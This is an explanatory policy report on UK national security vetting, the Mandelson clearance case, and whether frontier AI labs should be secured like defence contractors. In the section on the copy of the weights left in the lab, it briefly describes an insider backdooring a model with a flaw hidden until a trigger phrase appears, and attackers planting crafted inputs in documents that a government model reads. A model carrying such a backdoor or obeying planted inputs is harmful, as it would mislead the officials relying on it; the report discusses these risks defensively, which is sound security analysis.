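The applicant fills in a long security questionnaire and two others about their finances and internet use. UKSV then checks the applicant's convictions and credit history, as well as MI5's records. It also looks at the employer's records, which can include staff reports and sick leave. The checks may extend to other people named on the form, such as the applicant's partner.

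Next she uploads documents for the financial review. They may include three months of bank and credit card statements, payslips, mortgage and loan statements, and records of savings and investments. UKSV uses them to work out what she owns, owes, earns and spends, and considers her joint finances with any spouse or partner. An engineer paid partly in shares would probably have more to explain than most civil servants.

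A Vetting Clearance Officer then interviews her, usually by video and for about three hours. According to the *DV guidance pack for applicants* (2024), the subjects can include family, friends, health, alcohol and drugs, sexual history, money, travel, internet use and beliefs. UKSV accepts that some people find this distressing. The officer wants to know whether she is honest and reliable and whether anyone could bribe or blackmail her, and is not supposed to pass moral judgement. UKSV tells applicants that things they are ashamed of usually matter little to security, but that it may refuse or withdraw clearance if it finds they have lied. If she declines the interview, she cannot get the clearance.

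The officer also interviews her referees, and her supervisor may have to give information. The file then goes to a decision maker, who weighs anything worrying by its seriousness, how often it happened, why it happened, and whether she was open about it. The decision maker has several options besides a plain yes or no:

- grant clearance with aftercare, which usually means a further review of the worrying matter after 18 months to two years;
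- grant clearance with restrictions, to reduce a risk or a conflict of interest;
- refuse clearance and also review any clearance she already holds.

UKSV tells the sponsor the result first, and the sponsor passes it on to the applicant, according to the *UKSV National Security Vetting Solution application guidance*. UKSV will not say in advance how long a case will take, and it advises applicants not to resign from their current job until they know the outcome. It normally keeps their data for 15 years after the clearance ends.

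### Duties after clearance

Because vetting is only a "snapshot", as UKSV puts it, the employer and the employee both have continuing duties. UKSV sets these out in the second part of *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, which is for people who already hold clearance and was updated in February 2026. Anyone with CTC or above must report a change of name or nationality, a new partner, a divorce, or an arrest, caution or conviction, other than for minor traffic offences. People with SC or DV must also report a significant change in their finances, such as bankruptcy or a large inheritance. This would presumably include a lab employee who made a fortune selling company shares. DV holders must also report a new housemate, lodger or au pair.

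Holders of enhanced SC, DV and enhanced DV fill in a security appraisal form every year, and their manager adds an assessment. If they ignore reminders, the department may suspend the clearance or let it lapse. The company is expected to agree the best approach with the department. Line managers are partly responsible for watching for worrying behaviour, a job that may be unfamiliar to those who came from universities or software companies.

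Cleared staff are not allowed to state their clearance level on social media, so a lab could not easily recruit by searching online for engineers with DV. It can ask UKSV to transfer a new recruit's existing clearance, but UKSV decides whether the clearance is eligible. If the recruit has DV and the new job needs only SC, UKSV can extract the SC clearance from the DV.

### Refusal, withdrawal and appeal

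A department can withdraw clearance at any time if it loses confidence in the holder. UKSV says people who lose or fail to get clearance should hear the reasons where possible, but national security or confidentiality may prevent this.

Every government organisation that makes vetting decisions must have an internal appeal process, and a contractor's employees can use it. If they lose, they have 28 days to take the case to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel. A retired senior judge chairs the panel, which also has lay members from public service and business. It can recommend that the organisation restore the clearance, cancel the refusal or run the vetting again. Its recommendations are not binding, but the *Security Vetting Appeal Panel Terms of Reference* (2024) states that they are "invariably followed". The panel cannot award compensation.

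An engineer who already works for a lab therefore has better appeal rights than a lab that is refused FSC. But the panel does not hear appeals about BPSS checks or from job applicants rejected on security grounds. A lab that hires a specialist on condition of clearance might therefore lose that person without either of them learning why.

### Who decides

UKSV collects the evidence and assesses the risk for every department, but some departments have made the final decision themselves. Catherine Little, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, told MPs in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that these departments, including the Foreign Office, had "make recommendation" status, which meant that UKSV advised them and they decided. The Foreign Office had this status because nearly all its staff need DV, and officials thought it a practical way to handle the volume.

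Little said that the MOD did not have this status and that she had only worked in departments that had to accept UKSV's recommendation. Those presumably include the Cabinet Office, which she runs and which is now responsible for AISI. So even before 2026, a lab working for the MOD or AISI probably could not have asked its customer to overrule UKSV about one of its engineers.

Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the relevant department remains accountable for appointments and for managing vetting risks (Parallel Parliament, *Public Appointments*, 2026). UKSV judges how risky a person is, while the department and the contractor decide what work that person does and how closely to supervise it.

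### The Mandelson case

A dispute about an ambassador led the government to change these arrangements. In December 2024, before vetting had begun, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that Peter Mandelson, a former cabinet minister, would be ambassador to the United States. The Foreign Office had assumed that Mandelson did not need DV because he was a member of the House of Lords. Cabinet Office officials advised the Foreign Office to seek DV but left the decision to it.

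UKSV vetted Mandelson between 23 December 2024 and 28 January 2025, according to Starmer's statement to MPs, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). It used a priority process open to about 25 cases a year. Meanwhile, the Foreign Office let him enter its main building unaccompanied and see information up to SECRET. These details come from a Foreign Office letter to MPs, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026).

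On 28 January UKSV sent the Foreign Office a summary of about ten pages. The government later released a blank copy of part of the form in its *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026). The vetting officer ticks one box for the level of concern (low, moderate or high) and another for the outcome (approve, approve with risk management, or deny). According to the Foreign Office letter, UKSV rated the case a high concern and recommended denial. But UKSV also called it a "very borderline case" and recommended robust risk management.

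Ian Collard, the Foreign Office's director of security, did not read the summary. His team briefed him orally, and on 29 January he discussed the case with Sir Olly Robbins, the department's most senior official. Robbins told MPs that he had understood UKSV to be leaning towards refusal in a borderline case. The Foreign Office granted clearance, with measures to manage the risks. Nobody took a formal note of the meeting. An email recorded the decision and some of the measures, but Little told the Foreign Affairs Committee that it did not set out the risks.

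Starmer dismissed Mandelson in September 2025 over his links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In February 2026 the House of Commons passed a Humble Address, a motion that requires the government to hand over papers. Little oversaw the search for them and read UKSV's summary on 25 March. She told Starmer about it on 14 April. Until then, he had not known that a department could grant clearance against UKSV's advice. He then dismissed Robbins.

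On 17 April the government suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV. It later extended the suspension to all departments until a review of vetting is complete, according to a letter from the head of the civil service summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB* (2026).

The officials do not seem to have exceeded their powers. Robbins maintains that the vetting met normal standards despite political pressure, and that the decision belonged to the Foreign Office, as summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Sir Oliver Robbins KCMG CB* (2026). Little told MPs that officials had followed due process. The Foreign Office estimates that it went against UKSV's advice more than once a month. Collard felt pressure to reach a quick result but does not believe it affected his professional judgement. More seriously, two senior people settled a difficult case without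 reading the written advice and left little record of their reasons.

Much about the case is still unknown. UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026) records that in September 2026 a minister declined to tell Parliament which DV outcome the Foreign Office had recorded, citing the government's policy on individual personnel matters. In November Dame Emily Thornberry, chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, was still asking which meetings officials had kept Mandelson out of and what information they had withheld. AI labs would face a similar problem with any engineer cleared with restrictions. The engineer's own managers would do much of the daily enforcement, and they might also be under pressure to finish the project.

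### The Fulford review

On 20 April 2026 Starmer announced a short review by Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired appeal court judge. The review covers the lessons of the Mandelson case and of the national security vetting system, according to the official page for the *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026). Jarvis told Parliament that it would cover the whole DV process, including cases where departments had gone against UKSV's advice. In May the government expected Fulford to finish within about two months. He reports to the head of the civil service and the security minister, and the government plans to publish only a summary of his findings and recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

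By late November it had not done so. In July the Foreign Affairs Committee made recommendations on vetting in *The appointment of Peter Mandelson as British Ambassador to the United States* (2026). The government's reply in October did not answer them and deferred to Fulford, according to the committee's *Mandelson report* (2026). On 26 November Thornberry called the absence of Fulford's report "a real barrier to progress" in the committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026). Fulford's recommendations are therefore not public, and the suspension appears to remain in force.

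Neither the review's official page nor Jarvis's description of it mentions contractors, but their staff go through the same DV process as civil servants, so changes to the interviews, the checks or the recording of decisions would probably affect them too. If Fulford recommends making UKSV's advice permanently binding, that would matter most to companies whose customers used to be able to reject it, such as the Foreign Office's suppliers. It would change little for the MOD's suppliers.

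## The view that only work involving government secrets should be cleared

Frontier AI labs, like other companies, currently need FSC only for sites where they keep material at SECRET or above, however capable their models are. Supporters of this rule think clearance should cover only the rooms, computers and people that handle government material.

### The case for the present rule

The argument for this view is based on ownership. Under Ministry of Defence policy, departments still own the classified assets they give to suppliers and those that suppliers generate under contract, so the government has a good reason to inspect the places where a company keeps them. The government does not own a model that a lab built with its own money, so it lacks that reason to inspect the lab. A department that pays to use the model is a customer, and customers do not normally inspect the offices of every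 software company they buy from.

The rule also limits how many people the government has to investigate. Suppose twelve of a lab's 3,000 employees work on a SECRET project. The lab needs clearance for those twelve and for the director and managers who fill the security posts. The rest don't have to disclose their finances to the government, and vetting them would do little to protect the secret material because they have no access to it.

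Clearing only work that involves government secrets keeps costs proportionate. The MOD lets suppliers choose their own security arrangements if these meet the government's baseline, so a lab may need to fit out only one secure room. Bringing a whole training data centre up to the same standard would cost far more, and a single contract would be unlikely to cover it. Any delays also affect only the project that needs clearance. If every office and data centre needed it, a lab might have to wait for an adviser's review each time it opened a new one.

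The last argument is that if ministers required clearance for all government AI work, they would give established defence contractors an advantage. Newcomers can compete with those contractors now because FSC brings no advantage in bidding. The requirement would therefore conflict with the government's £180 million programme to buy from British AI start-ups and smaller firms. The Cabinet Office announced the programme's first two winners in *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

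### What labs do for the UK government now

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has signed a voluntary agreement with each of three leading labs. The first, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), covers AI tools for public services, research with AISI on the security risks of models, and ways to secure the supply chain for advanced AI. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists defence and security among the areas where the government and OpenAI may work together, and proposes a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

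The most detailed of the three agreements is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months and promises AISI priority technical access to the company's frontier models. Taking part will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind in later procurement. None of the three mentions a classification tier or a security clearance.

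Much of the labs' everyday work for government is at OFFICIAL. Civil servants use Redbox to summarise and redraft documents. In July 2025 it ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and officials could use it for material up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE but not for SECRET, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. Another tool, Consult, uses an OpenAI model to sort the public's responses to consultations, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. Anthropic is helping to build an assistant for the government's public website, starting with advice on finding work. Consult and this assistant presumably stay within OFFICIAL too, since they deal mainly with what members of the public write.

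**Testing by AISI.** Anthropic and OpenAI have given the AI Security Institute (AISI) access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, republished from the New York Times, reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and that it released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI has about 100 employees, some from the intelligence agencies. It shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Some of that research may well be SECRET, but the public cannot tell.

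AISI's testing gives the government a lab's confidential information, but it need not involve keeping government secrets at the lab. If a finding were classified SECRET, AISI could brief the lab's vetted employees on it in a government building.

The arrangement's weakness is that the labs can end it. They also do not tell AISI how they train their leading models. A peer said in a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that the government would continue to rely on existing regulators in each sector.

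AISI could also lose its early access because of decisions in Washington. Under a US executive order of June 2026, labs would voluntarily let the US government preview new models before any other trusted partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Requiring FSC for AISI's testing would solve neither problem, and might give labs a reason to leave a voluntary scheme.

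Some AI work for defence and intelligence is certainly classified. In September 2025 the MOD announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud, which is part of the same company as Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened* says that defence intelligence and national security specialists will use Google Cloud's technology, including AI, to share classified information with the United States. Google Cloud (2025) describes the platform as "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks) and says it will hire a dedicated team in the UK to manage it.

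Neither announcement gives a tier. John Healey, as Defence Secretary, said the deal would build up "our world-leading secret tech", which could refer to the SECRET tier or just be a figure of speech. Google Cloud has American authorisation to handle secret and top secret data on the same platform, so it could probably handle either in Britain.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reportedly stores information for the intelligence agencies GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 and supplies them with AI tools, according to ITPro's *UK spy agencies supercharge espionage efforts with AWS data deal*. The MOD has its own chatbots. One runs an OpenAI model on the MOD's cloud and uses a chosen set of defence documents to answer questions about security rules, according to Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the MOD's procurement arm. Another, Chat-MoD, helps staff draft emails and summarise text, according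 to *Soldier*'s *Move over Chat GPT*.

Officials also use frontier models to look for weaknesses in government computer systems. Paul Chichester, director of operations at the National Cyber Security Centre, said they were finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, as reported in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*. A list of unrepaired flaws in an important system could be classified SECRET. If a lab's commercial servers produced such a list, the lab would be holding classified material on its own premises and would need FSC under the current rule.

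Companies must keep their clearance secret, so a lab's silence about FSC is not evidence that it has or lacks clearance. The public can find out that Google Cloud has a classified contract, but not which of its sites, if any, the government has cleared.

### Two ways to use a model on secret data

A department that wants to use a lab's model on secret data can send the data to the lab. The lab then holds classified material and needs FSC, which places requirements on its board, buildings and networks. Alternatively, the lab can install a copy of the model on a network that belongs to the government or to a cloud company with the necessary clearance. The lab's own offices then hold nothing secret, so only the engineers who work on that network need vetting.

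In the earlier example, the MOD's SECRET warship records went to the Canadian-owned company in London. If the model goes to the MOD instead, the work might proceed as follows. The document handling is based on the description of American systems in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026).

1. The company supplies a copy of its ordinary weights, and the MOD loads it onto computers inside a SECRET network.
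2. The MOD checks the installed system. A defence minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament in January 2026 that AI systems used in UK defence must be safe, robust and secure and must pass assurance checks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026). These checks apply to the system, not to the whole company that made the model.
3. The MOD puts the maintenance records into a secure library on the same network. The library indexes passages by meaning, so a search for pump failures can also find a report about a leaking seal. Users can search only the records they have permission to see.
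4. A naval engineer asks which ships have reported a particular pump fault. The system searches the library and passes the relevant records to the model with her question.
5. The model writes an answer from those records. Its weights do not change, so it learns nothing permanently, and the MOD can set the system to delete the question and answer when the session ends.
6. An engineer from the company, whom the MOD has sponsored for a Security Check, visits to fix faults and install new versions.
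7. When the contract ends, the MOD deletes its copy of the model. The records have never left the network.

This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, suits searching and summarising. Predicting which pump will fail next might require training the model on thousands of records, and anyone who asked it the right question could then extract those records from the weights. German quotes Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, warns that an intelligence officer who worked on Iraq could ask such a model for the names of agents in Asia. In the warship case, the MOD would probably own the classified contents of the trained copy, so a lab should settle the rights to the adapted weights before it signs a contract.

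A private company may still need site clearance when the model is installed on someone else's network. If a cloud company runs the network in its own data centre, that data centre needs FSC. A company such as Google, which makes models and also runs cloud services, may therefore need a cleared site either way. If the Canadian-owned company's engineers wanted to maintain the model from their London office, they would need a terminal there with access to SECRET material, so the office would probably need clearance.

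The government also benefits because an installed copy is harder for outsiders to switch off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable from foreign users, and a British minister told the Lords that both had become unavailable worldwide. A copy on an isolated MOD network could technically keep running through a similar order, although it would stop receiving updates and the supplier might have to demand its return.

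The MOD is also paying to let the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without replacing the systems around them. Arondite, a British defence company, has a £3.1 million contract for the work, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026).

### How the United States does it

The US Department of Defense has gone further than the MOD publicly has, and it mostly brings the models to its own classified networks. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on those networks. Under a 2024 deal, AWS and Palantir, a data-analysis company, ran the cloud services and software that hosted it. In July 2025 the department's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025).

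*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed in May 2026 to supply AI for US Department of Defense networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information up to secret, and Level 7 is for top secret and other highly sensitive information. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight already had permission to operate at those levels. Anthropic was not among them because it had fallen out with the department over limits on how the military could use Claude.

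OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out some of the agreement's terms. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and that it operates its own safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden uses. It also says that engineers with security clearance work alongside the military and that cleared safety researchers are involved. OpenAI does not mention any requirement to clear its ordinary offices or the data centres where it trains models.

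These terms show that a lab may need more vetted people than the warship example suggests. An engineer who only repairs the software might see few secrets, but a researcher checking whether the customer is misusing the model may have to read the customer's questions, which may be secret on a secret network. A lab that wanted the same oversight in Britain would have to put more of its staff through vetting and give them wider access.

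The American contracts also suggest that a lab's secret and commercial work are hard to keep separate. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. All four of the 2025 contracts provide for the lab and the military to exchange information. Engineers on such projects learn what military users need and where the model fails. British rules would stop the engineers from reusing classified material in a commercial product without consent, but they would still remember the general lessons.

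Installation can also be slow. Work on a version of ChatGPT for the department's unclassified AI portal began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it arrived in August, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). At that pace, the public might be able to buy a newer model before the military received the previous one.

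Even so, the American experience supports the view that labs can do highly classified work without turning the whole company into a secure site. Britain may follow the same pattern. In September 2026 the MOD's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the US department's AI office agreed to work together on AI systems that both countries' forces can use, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

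### The copy left in the lab

The main objection is that the same weights exist in two places with very different protection. The government's copy is kept on isolated systems and handled by vetted staff, while the original remains on the lab's commercial servers, which the government may never have inspected. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the model would try to steal it from the lab, so the controls on the government's copy would not prevent the theft.

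A stolen copy could also help an enemy attack the government's system. The enemy could privately test the copy for inputs that make it give wrong answers, then try to plant those inputs in documents that the MOD's copy would read. An insider at the lab could do worse by tampering with the model before delivery, and the MOD would then carry the flaw into its own secure network.

Defenders of the present rule reply that clearance exists to protect government secrets, and that it does so here. If the model only looks up the warship records and never trains on them, the lab's original copy of the weights contains none of them, so a thief who took it would learn nothing about the ships. They can add that stolen weights are equally dangerous whether or not the lab works for the government. If a defence contract obliged a lab to secure its entire business, the lab could refuse the contract, and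 the MOD would lose a supplier without the weights becoming any safer. On this argument, a government that fears the theft of weights should regulate labs according to the models they build rather than who their customers are.

The reply is convincing about secrets but weaker about tampering, because the harm then falls on the government's own system. The MOD's checks might miss a flaw designed to stay hidden until a particular phrase appeared. The MOD could reduce the risk by asking for the engineers who prepare its copy to be vetted, since vetting can cover people able to do as much damage as a leak. It could also confirm that the file it installs is identical to the one it tested. But many other people will have worked on the model during training, and vetting them all would go well beyond the limited clearance this view defends.

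The present rule also lets the lab decide how well to protect its original weights. A lab has strong commercial reasons to guard its most valuable property. But if a hostile state stole a model and used it to attack British hospitals or power stations, the lab would suffer only a small part of the harm, so it may spend less on security than the country needs.

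## The view that whole frontier AI labs should be secured like defence contractors

Some people want the state to protect a lab's own models the way it protects warship designs, even if the lab has no classified contract. They argue that the theft of a leading model would harm the country so much that the lab should not decide alone how well to guard it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this view in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted to protect model weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries that let a lab train a better model with the same computing power. He thought the discoveries needed protection sooner, because a lab can use them in every later model. He estimated that they could be worth as much to China as a tenfold or greater increase in computing power.

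### Who holds the view and what they ask for

Aschenbrenner wants data centres to have no connection to outside networks and to be guarded as heavily as a secure military base. Researchers would work in secure rooms, undergo severe vetting and constant monitoring, and have less freedom to leave. Each would know only part of the lab's secrets, and nobody could run code without other people's approval. A body such as the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, would regularly try to break in to test the defences. He would protect the computers that serve customers just as heavily, because they also hold copies of the weights.

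Later versions of this view are more selective. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Arnold, a political scientist, would leave low-risk models unregulated. He would identify high-risk models by features such as strategic planning ability and usefulness for both civilian and military purposes. For these models he wants cleared staff and data centres that the government audits. Although he has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, he also wants a new classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. The government would share the cost.

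A US law requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for its AI contractors. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Mahmood (2026) argues that Congress should have the Pentagon impose minimum standards on every American AI developer, contractor or not. Security rules would then no longer depend on government contracts, although Mahmood does not ask for every employee to hold a clearance.

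Others want only more help from the intelligence agencies. In July 2026 former US officials told a congressional committee that the agencies should do more to protect AI companies from spies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already directs security agencies to work with willing AI companies, and help with vetting staff is one of the options it lists, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains.

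### Few British voices

All these proposals concern American labs. Few people in Britain seem to have called publicly for the same, and British committees and companies worry more about losing access to American models than about spies stealing them. The House of Commons science committee warned in July 2026 that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy asked the government to say which technologies Britain must control. The government declined to publish a list, partly because it might show hostile states where the country is weak.

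RUSI leans against this view. It accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but warns against letting a small circle of security officials decide who may use the models. The government prefers cooperation, and Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that working closely with industry had improved the security of AI models.

Two British ideas come closer to the whole-lab view. In 2024 the government considered having MI5 vet key researchers in a small proportion of university work, mainly work with both civilian and military uses, according to The Record. That would have extended vetting to people with no defence contract, though in universities rather than companies. The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reports that BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK more recently agreed to help shape the security requirements of a model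 that the British lab Cosine plans to build. Defence companies might ask Cosine for protections like their own, which it would then adopt to please customers rather than to obey the government.

### The four premises

The argument for securing whole labs depends on four claims:

1. Weights and training methods have military value.
2. Hostile states will try to take them.
3. A company cannot keep out a determined state on its own.
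4. The defence industry has a working system for this threat.

There is good evidence that frontier models have military value. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models began completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, and that they outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in chemistry and biology. But that value may not last long. AISI found that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so a state that can wait half a year may not need to steal a closed model. Aschenbrenner had expected the best closed models to pull far ahead of open ones, because the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods.

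Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that the gap is narrow because China is already copying American work. Mahmood argues this, citing distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges of this kind through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If he is right, the models are valuable enough to copy on an industrial scale. But this copying uses the product that the lab sells to the public, so guards and vetted staff would do little to stop it. The case for heavy security is stronger if models become able to do AI research. Aschenbrenner's worst fear is that China steals such a model and uses it to build better ones, in which case a lead of a few months could decide the outcome.

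The easiest claim to support is that hostile states are interested in AI labs. The NSA says that foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" AI companies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The difficulty for Britain is that much of the most advanced AI is developed overseas, as Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament (UK Defence Journal). Clearing an American lab's London office would not protect model weights stored in the United States.

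Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that, even after a company's own crash security programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. Parts of Aschenbrenner's account are now out of date. He wrote in 2024 that labs did almost no background checks. Anthropic now says it vets staff strictly, and it hired 33 people for counter-intelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, compared with nine in all of 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026).

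Mahmood gives a better reason to doubt that companies will do enough, which is that most of the harm from a theft would fall on the country. This is a good argument for minimum standards or public money, but it does not show that the standards should come from the clearance system.

The claim about the defence industry is the weakest. Defense One notes that US officials have concluded several times that China stole data on military aircraft. Aschenbrenner's own examples of what spies can do include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Dominic Cummings, a former chief adviser to the prime minister, says China breached the British government's most sensitive systems in 2020, but the Cabinet Office denies this, according to The Record's *'Categorically untrue' that China hacked UK intelligence systems, say officials*. None of this proves that clearance is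 useless, since thefts might have been more common without it.

Even SECRET controls may not stop the most capable states, so anyone who wants to protect weights from China's best spies should ask for TOP SECRET controls and Developed Vetting (DV), which are much more expensive and intrusive.

### What UK clearance would supply

If ministers had the legal power to apply the British system to a lab's own models, they would first have to choose a tier for the weights. The table compares the main demands with what FSC, Security Check (SC) and DV provide.

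| Demand | What the UK system would supply | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted researchers | SC for regular access to SECRET, DV for TOP SECRET | Integrity tests and limits on leaving for a rival |
| Guarded data centres | FSC for each British site, with a security review and regular inspections | A military-style guard force; any control over sites abroad |
| Isolated networks | Handling rules for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems | A way to serve the public from the same weights |
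| Secure rooms | Private rooms without phones at SECRET, accredited rooms at TOP SECRET | Little |
| Compartments | Codewords that limit the most sensitive material to named people | A decision on which training methods need them |
| Counter-intelligence support | Checks of MI5 records, a security adviser and a duty to report incidents | Officers looking for spies inside the lab |
| Break-in tests by an intelligence agency | Nothing under FSC itself | The tests |

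The isolated network is the hardest requirement to apply to an AI lab. A shipbuilder can keep a secret design on a closed system because only its customer needs the ship. A lab earns money by letting millions of people query its model over the internet, so the computers holding the weights must accept outside traffic. If ministers classified a commercial model's weights as SECRET, it is hard to see how the lab could keep selling access to it under the present handling rules. Ministers could classify only unreleased models, but each one would then have to be declassified at launch, when copies spread to many more computers.

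FSC inspections are far too infrequent to catch a spy at work, so counter-intelligence would also need a new arrangement. The National Protective Security Authority, which advises British organisations on physical and personnel security, is writing guidance for critical infrastructure and wider industry, according to the government's reply to the Joint Committee. A lab with only guidance would still be responsible for detecting spies itself.

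### A working day in a cleared lab

If a London lab's newest, unreleased model were classified SECRET, a researcher there who had passed her Security Check would have to leave her phone and smartwatch outside the secure part of the building and work on a network with no internet connection. If she needed free software that she could once have downloaded in seconds, a colleague would have to check it and carry it across to the isolated network. She could use an AI coding assistant only if the lab had installed one on that network.

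Later she has a call with the lab's California office. She can discuss deadlines on an ordinary line, but she cannot explain the training method unless her colleagues are cleared to hear it and the line is approved for SECRET. If they fly over to see the work, the lab may have to give 20 working days' notice of the visit, as defence suppliers normally do. She also asks for permission to publish a result she wants to present at a conference. She has recently moved in with a new partner and must report the change.

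She will probably do most of this work in the office. If the model were TOP SECRET, she could never take the work home, and she would need DV. The lab's lawyers and sales staff could keep working much as before in an open part of the same building.

### Everyone, or only those who can reach the weights

A whole lab could be secured without clearing everyone in it. Aschenbrenner wants all research staff in secure rooms, but he thinks only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of any one discovery. Just Security proposes tiered vetting. Most staff would need only basic screening, while people who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would be vetted more closely. The few who can move a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face the most rigorous checks.

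Britain could copy this with its existing vetting levels. In a hypothetical lab with 3,000 employees, perhaps 2,500 would need only the basic BPSS check, 400 would need SC and 100 would need DV. Clearing everyone would mean 3,000 cases instead of 500, and most of the extra 2,500 would be for people who could not copy the model even if a foreign state bribed them.

Clearing only some of the staff works if the lab's computer systems block everyone else's access to the weights. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people at the labs could access the most important secrets. A lab in that position should reduce the number of people with access before it vets anyone, which might do more good than the vetting.

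Training methods are harder to protect than model weights, because people remember them and talk about them. In October 2026, researchers called for tighter control of what employees can access in response to an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI, according to DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*. A hidden microphone can record people discussing a training method without anyone accessing the weights, so a lab would also need to control who enters its meeting rooms, including cleaners and visitors.

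### Research speed and recruitment

Critics say such security would slow research and drive good people away. Aschenbrenner replies that a country is better off keeping 90% of its speed than having rivals steal everything. He admits that a lab acting alone might lose ground to its competitors, so he wants every lab to accept the same delay. He also expects governments to impose harsh security eventually, and thinks it will hurt research less if labs build up to it gradually.

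His reply depends on the size of the delay, and the 10% figure is only illustrative. Mahmood puts America's lead over China at about seven months. A lab that works 10% more slowly for a year loses 1.2 months of progress, so the security is worthwhile if it denies China more than 1.2 months of progress. A lab that works 40% more slowly loses 4.8 months, which is most of the lead. Judging by the researcher's day in London, the slowdown could well exceed 10% for people who depend on outside software and colleagues abroad.

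There is little direct evidence of how clearance rules would affect AI research. In December 2026 the NSA was considering rules that could require clearances for AI work on cryptography and give the agency a first look at the findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). Even the prospect of clearance rules may therefore pause research in a sensitive field, though the episode does not show how fast cleared researchers would work once the rules were settled.

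The evidence on recruitment is a little better. According to figures that Just Security cites, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that the US government could not clear outside experts fast enough in a crisis, and that some clearances are open only to American citizens. British rules are less strict about citizenship, but the problem exists in the UK too. Richard Drax, then a Conservative MP, published a 2024 Commons exchange in which he complained that defence companies could not hire AI graduates because "they are all Chinese". The deputy prime minister replied that vetting would probably rule out a number of them.

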